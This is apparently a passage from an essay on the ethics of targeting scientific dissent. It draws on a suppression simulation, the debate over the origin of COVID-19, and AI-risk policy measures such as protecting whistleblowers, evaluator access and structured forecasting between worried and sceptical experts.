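In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that targeting dissent as an obstacle to public policy is "both misguided and dangerous". Coates says they distinguish three ways of targeting dissent: masking disagreement by emphasising the consensus, silencing dissenters, and discrediting them.

Targeting dissenters risks frightening legitimate critics. De Melo-Martín and Intemann think nobody has a reliable criterion for harmful dissent. A researcher who watches colleagues discredit a dissenter therefore can't be sure of avoiding the same treatment, and the safest course is to say nothing, even about a real mistake.

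Targeting dissent can also increase the distrust that made it persuasive. Coates cites research suggesting that people trust science less when they learn that scientists have suppressed dissent, but he also cites studies suggesting that even modest dissent makes people less willing to accept scientific findings. Officials may therefore lose public support whether they target dissent or leave it alone, though they will probably find it harder to recover if they are caught hiding something.

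Critics call targeting dissent misguided because the underlying dispute may be about values rather than facts. American regulators declared the emergency contraceptive Plan B safe and effective for females of all ages, but the government kept restrictions on selling it to girls under 17 until the courts overturned the policy. Another safety study would not have changed the mind of someone who supported the restrictions on moral grounds. Calling such a person anti-science misrepresents their objection and makes the real disagreement harder to discuss.

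De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather make science more trustworthy. They think we can tolerate quite a lot of harmful dissent if people trust scientists, and that Mbeki would have paid little attention to the AIDS dissenters if he had trusted the mainstream. They recommend making values transparent where possible, creating more opportunities for public criticism, using more varied methods and recruiting more varied scientists. *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust* specifies that the trust should be warranted, so better publicity would not be enough.

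Katherine Furman finds much of this convincing but thinks it underestimates how hard it is for laypeople to see value judgements like those in the consumer price index. Furman says this difficulty rules out several of the proposals, including greater transparency and more public criticism. The same problem arises with AI. METR can publish its three ways of scoring a model that cheats, but few readers will realise that choosing between them depends partly on which mistake would be worse.

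Furman's objection is less of a problem for the proposals for varied methods and varied scientists, because those proposals rely on insiders to notice the judgements. She also thinks laypeople can debate values in policy perfectly well, and cites Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum.

The alternative has a bigger weakness: trust takes years to build, and a campaign against scientists can destroy it faster. An official in South Africa in 2000 could not have waited for a more diverse medical profession. Building trust is a good way to prevent harmful dissent from spreading, but it is little help to someone who has to respond soon.

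### Leuschner's limited targeting

Leuschner defends one form of targeting, which is to reveal that dissent has been manufactured. She argues that we need this to identify detrimental dissent at all. Nobody can tell that a think tank is behind a set of apparently independent objections until somebody traces the money and the people.

She draws on what the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls a Millian argument against the freedom of inquiry. John Stuart Mill defended free discussion largely because it helps people choose and pursue their own way of life. Kitcher replies that some research hinders this in an unequal society. His main example is research into whether one race or sex is naturally less able. Prejudiced people will overrate weak evidence of inferiority, while evidence of equality will do little to help those who suffer from the prejudice. Mill's own reasons therefore count against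 an unlimited right to do such research. Kitcher thinks researchers have a moral duty to refrain from it, but he opposes a ban, partly because a ban would make the suppressed idea look like a forbidden truth.

The argument extends fairly easily to climate change, since research that delays action can leave people in poor countries with fewer choices about how to live. But the argument is dangerous in an open dispute. A pessimist could use it against any reassuring study of AI, arguing that mistaken reassurance might kill everyone, and a sceptic could use it against any alarming study that might delay medicines. Leuschner's conclusion is safer than the argument behind it, because revealing who organised a campaign leaves the research available for anyone to read.

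Nash, in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science*, goes further than Leuschner and argues that targeting is sometimes the best option overall, because leaving dissent alone can also be misguided and dangerous, and relying heavily on public education has its own risks. This is right in principle, since it would be strange if responding never did less harm than doing nothing. But an editor can't tell from this argument which exceptional cases call for targeting.

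### A model of suppressed evidence

Coates tested the most severe response with a computer model similar to Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner's model of propaganda. Ten scientists compare two theories, one that works 50 per cent of the time and one that works 51 per cent of the time. In a typical version, each scientist tests their preferred theory 100 times per round and sends the results to a journal. One journal publishes results at random, while the other sends them to reviewers and hides any result that every reviewer considers evidence against their own preferred theory.

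The journal that hid dissent usually made the scientists less likely to agree on the better theory. The theories are so similar that if we test each 100 times, the worse one will do better by luck about 42 per cent of the time. A few such results early on can persuade most of the scientists to prefer the worse theory. These scientists then review new results and reject the evidence that would have corrected them. Having scientists occasionally test the less popular theory did not fully solve this problem, because the journal hid those results too.

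Coates then added a biased agent, who always tests the worse theory and gets results three percentage points too favourable on average. Hiding dissent still usually made the scientists less likely to favour the better theory. When the journal published at random, the biased results sometimes misled the scientists, but they then tested the worse theory themselves and discovered their mistake. When the journal hid dissent, they could become permanently stuck with the worse theory. Hiding dissent did better than publishing at random only with at least three biased agents among ten honest scientists, or four if the honest ones sometimes explored. Both journals did very badly with that many biased agents, and Coates suspects that the advantage of hiding dissent may be an artefact of the model.

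The one clear advantage of suppression was speed. When the journal published at random for long enough before it began to hide dissent, the scientists reached the right answer as often as they did with random publication throughout, and sooner. This gives some support to the South African Medical Journal, which acted after scientists had gathered a great deal of evidence about HIV, but it doesn't support closing a new question quickly unless an urgent decision makes a fast answer worth a higher risk of error.

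The model is too simple to show how much evidence is enough. The simulated reviewers also reject whatever contradicts their own opinion, whereas a careful editor would reject only work that met some criterion for harmful dissent. Coates defends this assumption by citing studies in which real reviewers favoured manuscripts that agreed with them. His results are therefore a good warning about how suppression would work in practice, even with a perfect criterion.

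### The origin of COVID-19

In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* supporting their colleagues in China and condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Their reasons were understandable, because Chinese scientists were facing wild accusations during an emergency. The next month, five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made.

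This changed in May 2021, when eighteen scientists wrote in *Science* that both a natural origin and a laboratory accident remained viable and deserved a proper investigation. President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to look again, and Facebook stopped removing the claim. In June, *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure of competing interests from Peter Daszak, who had organised the 2020 statement. The statement had declared none, although his organisation had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion.

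None of this showed that the virus came from a laboratory. Two papers published in *Science* in 2022 strengthened the case for an animal origin by showing that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals. But nobody has found an infected animal that started the outbreak. By early 2025 the FBI favoured a laboratory origin, as did the CIA and the US Department of Energy, both with low confidence. Four other American agencies leaned towards an animal origin, also with low confidence. That June a World Health Organization advisory group said that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information the group had requested.

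The mistake in 2020 was to treat the virus's origin as settled. "Came from a laboratory" could mean at least two very different things: that somebody had engineered the virus, or that a worker had accidentally caught a natural virus in a laboratory. There was better evidence against the first claim than against the second, but the statement in *The Lancet* condemned both. That condemnation would have been premature even if scientists had later proved that the virus came from an animal.

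It is hard to say how much harm this did. China's refusal to share data probably did far more than the statement to prevent an investigation. But the condemnation gave people a reason to distrust scientists on other questions, and the missing disclosure made that distrust look justified. The condemnation may also have made researchers reluctant to raise the subject, though nobody has measured how many kept quiet.

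Complaints of censorship during the pandemic also concerned matters other than its origin. *Censorship and Suppression of Covid-19 Heterodoxy* (Shir-Raz, Elisha and colleagues, 2022) examines the experiences of doctors and scientists who challenged the health authorities on such matters. Their accounts are good evidence of how they felt about their treatment, but weak evidence that their claims deserved more attention.

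Expert bodies could avoid some of this by publishing minority reports. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* recommends them to make uncertainty visible, and mentions a proposal to copy the dissenting opinions of the US Supreme Court. A minority report on the origin of the virus could have rejected the engineering claim while explaining why an accident was still possible. A lobby could quote a single dissenter as if half the committee agreed, so each report should say how many members support it.

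### Responses to dissent about AI

Since none of the AI dissenters examined clearly met the four conditions, the severe responses are hard to justify. Some milder measures would be useful even without a verdict, because they would make it easier to find out who is right.

One response is **protecting employees who speak out**. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to IBTimes Australia. Outsiders can't check this unless people who still work there can speak. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose vested shares for criticising the company. Almost a quarter of the first signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" signed anonymously. Protection should also cover a safety researcher who thinks that colleagues are exaggerating. It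 need not cover publishing details that would help an attacker, if staff can take those details to a regulator. The protection is not working if people criticise their employers only after resigning.

**Independent access for evaluators** matters more as models become harder to understand. According to Insider.gr, Bloomberg Economics analyst Michael Deng notes that OpenAI describes its latest model as safer than earlier ones, but that the model may also be less transparent. If evaluators need the company's permission to publish, their findings can't settle such a question for anyone else. The access agreement should let them publish alarming and reassuring results, with a short delay for security problems. If a long series of reports contained nothing unwelcome to the company, that would be a reason to examine the agreement.

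**Disclosure of funding** should cover donors who fear AI as well as companies that sell it. For example, Open Philanthropy paid for the best-known attempt to bring the two sides together, and its staff helped find the participants who were worried about AI. Its involvement doesn't discredit the results, but knowing about it helps readers judge how well those participants represent other people who are worried about AI.

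### Bringing worried and sceptical forecasters together

The exercise took place over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in 2024. The participants were 11 experts in the field who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. They read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers were due soon, usually by 2030, and would change their minds about the danger. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

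At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1 per cent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the medians were 20 and 0.12 per cent. The discussion did not cause all of this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously.

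Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. One of the best cruxes was whether the evaluators now called METR would find certain autonomous abilities in AI before 2030. But by the participants' own figures, the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

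The sceptics and the worried group agreed much more about the long run. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median forecast of 30 per cent and the worried group 40 per cent. Some sceptics considered even a 1 per cent risk very high, and one thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity as they would to a 25 per cent chance. The two groups may therefore have been closer on policy than their forecasts suggest.

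Later results have not vindicated either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 resolved questions from a larger tournament held in 2022. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. Sceptics whose case relied on slow progress should take this seriously. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear connection with how dangerous they thought AI was.

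Superforecasters now expect AI progress to be at least as fast as experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. The participants were not the same people as in 2023, so the results don't show that any particular sceptic changed their mind. But they suggest that people can come to agree about the speed of progress and still disagree about the danger.

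Structured disagreement rarely ends with one side giving up. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports a survey of 29 scholars who had worked with their opponents on 13 projects, mostly not about AI. About 34 per cent said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said that nobody had, and 41 per cent said that it was complicated. Many had at least learned when each side's theory worked. The survey included only people who had finished their projects, so it probably makes the method look more successful than it is.

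Evidence may eventually help with disputes about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments from a popular podcast and finds that people disagree mainly about causes and predictions, and less about morals. If so, de Melo-Martín and Intemann's warning about mistaking values for facts applies less to this dispute than to the one over contraception. But the podcast guests were arguing about whether a disaster will happen, and values matter more when legislators decide what to ban.

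For now, an official should not treat the forecasts as measurements. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor again object to basing policy on such numbers. The 2023 exercise supports their objection, because two careful groups studied the same material for weeks and still ended with estimates that differed by a factor of more than 160.

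Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a new project in which AI systems forecast harms from AI, ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of the largest disaster at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. Nobody can safely wait to see whether that forecast is right, but we will find out whether the smaller disasters happen. Sceptics and pessimists could write down now how much they would change their estimates for the largest disaster if several smaller ones, or none, happened by 2030.
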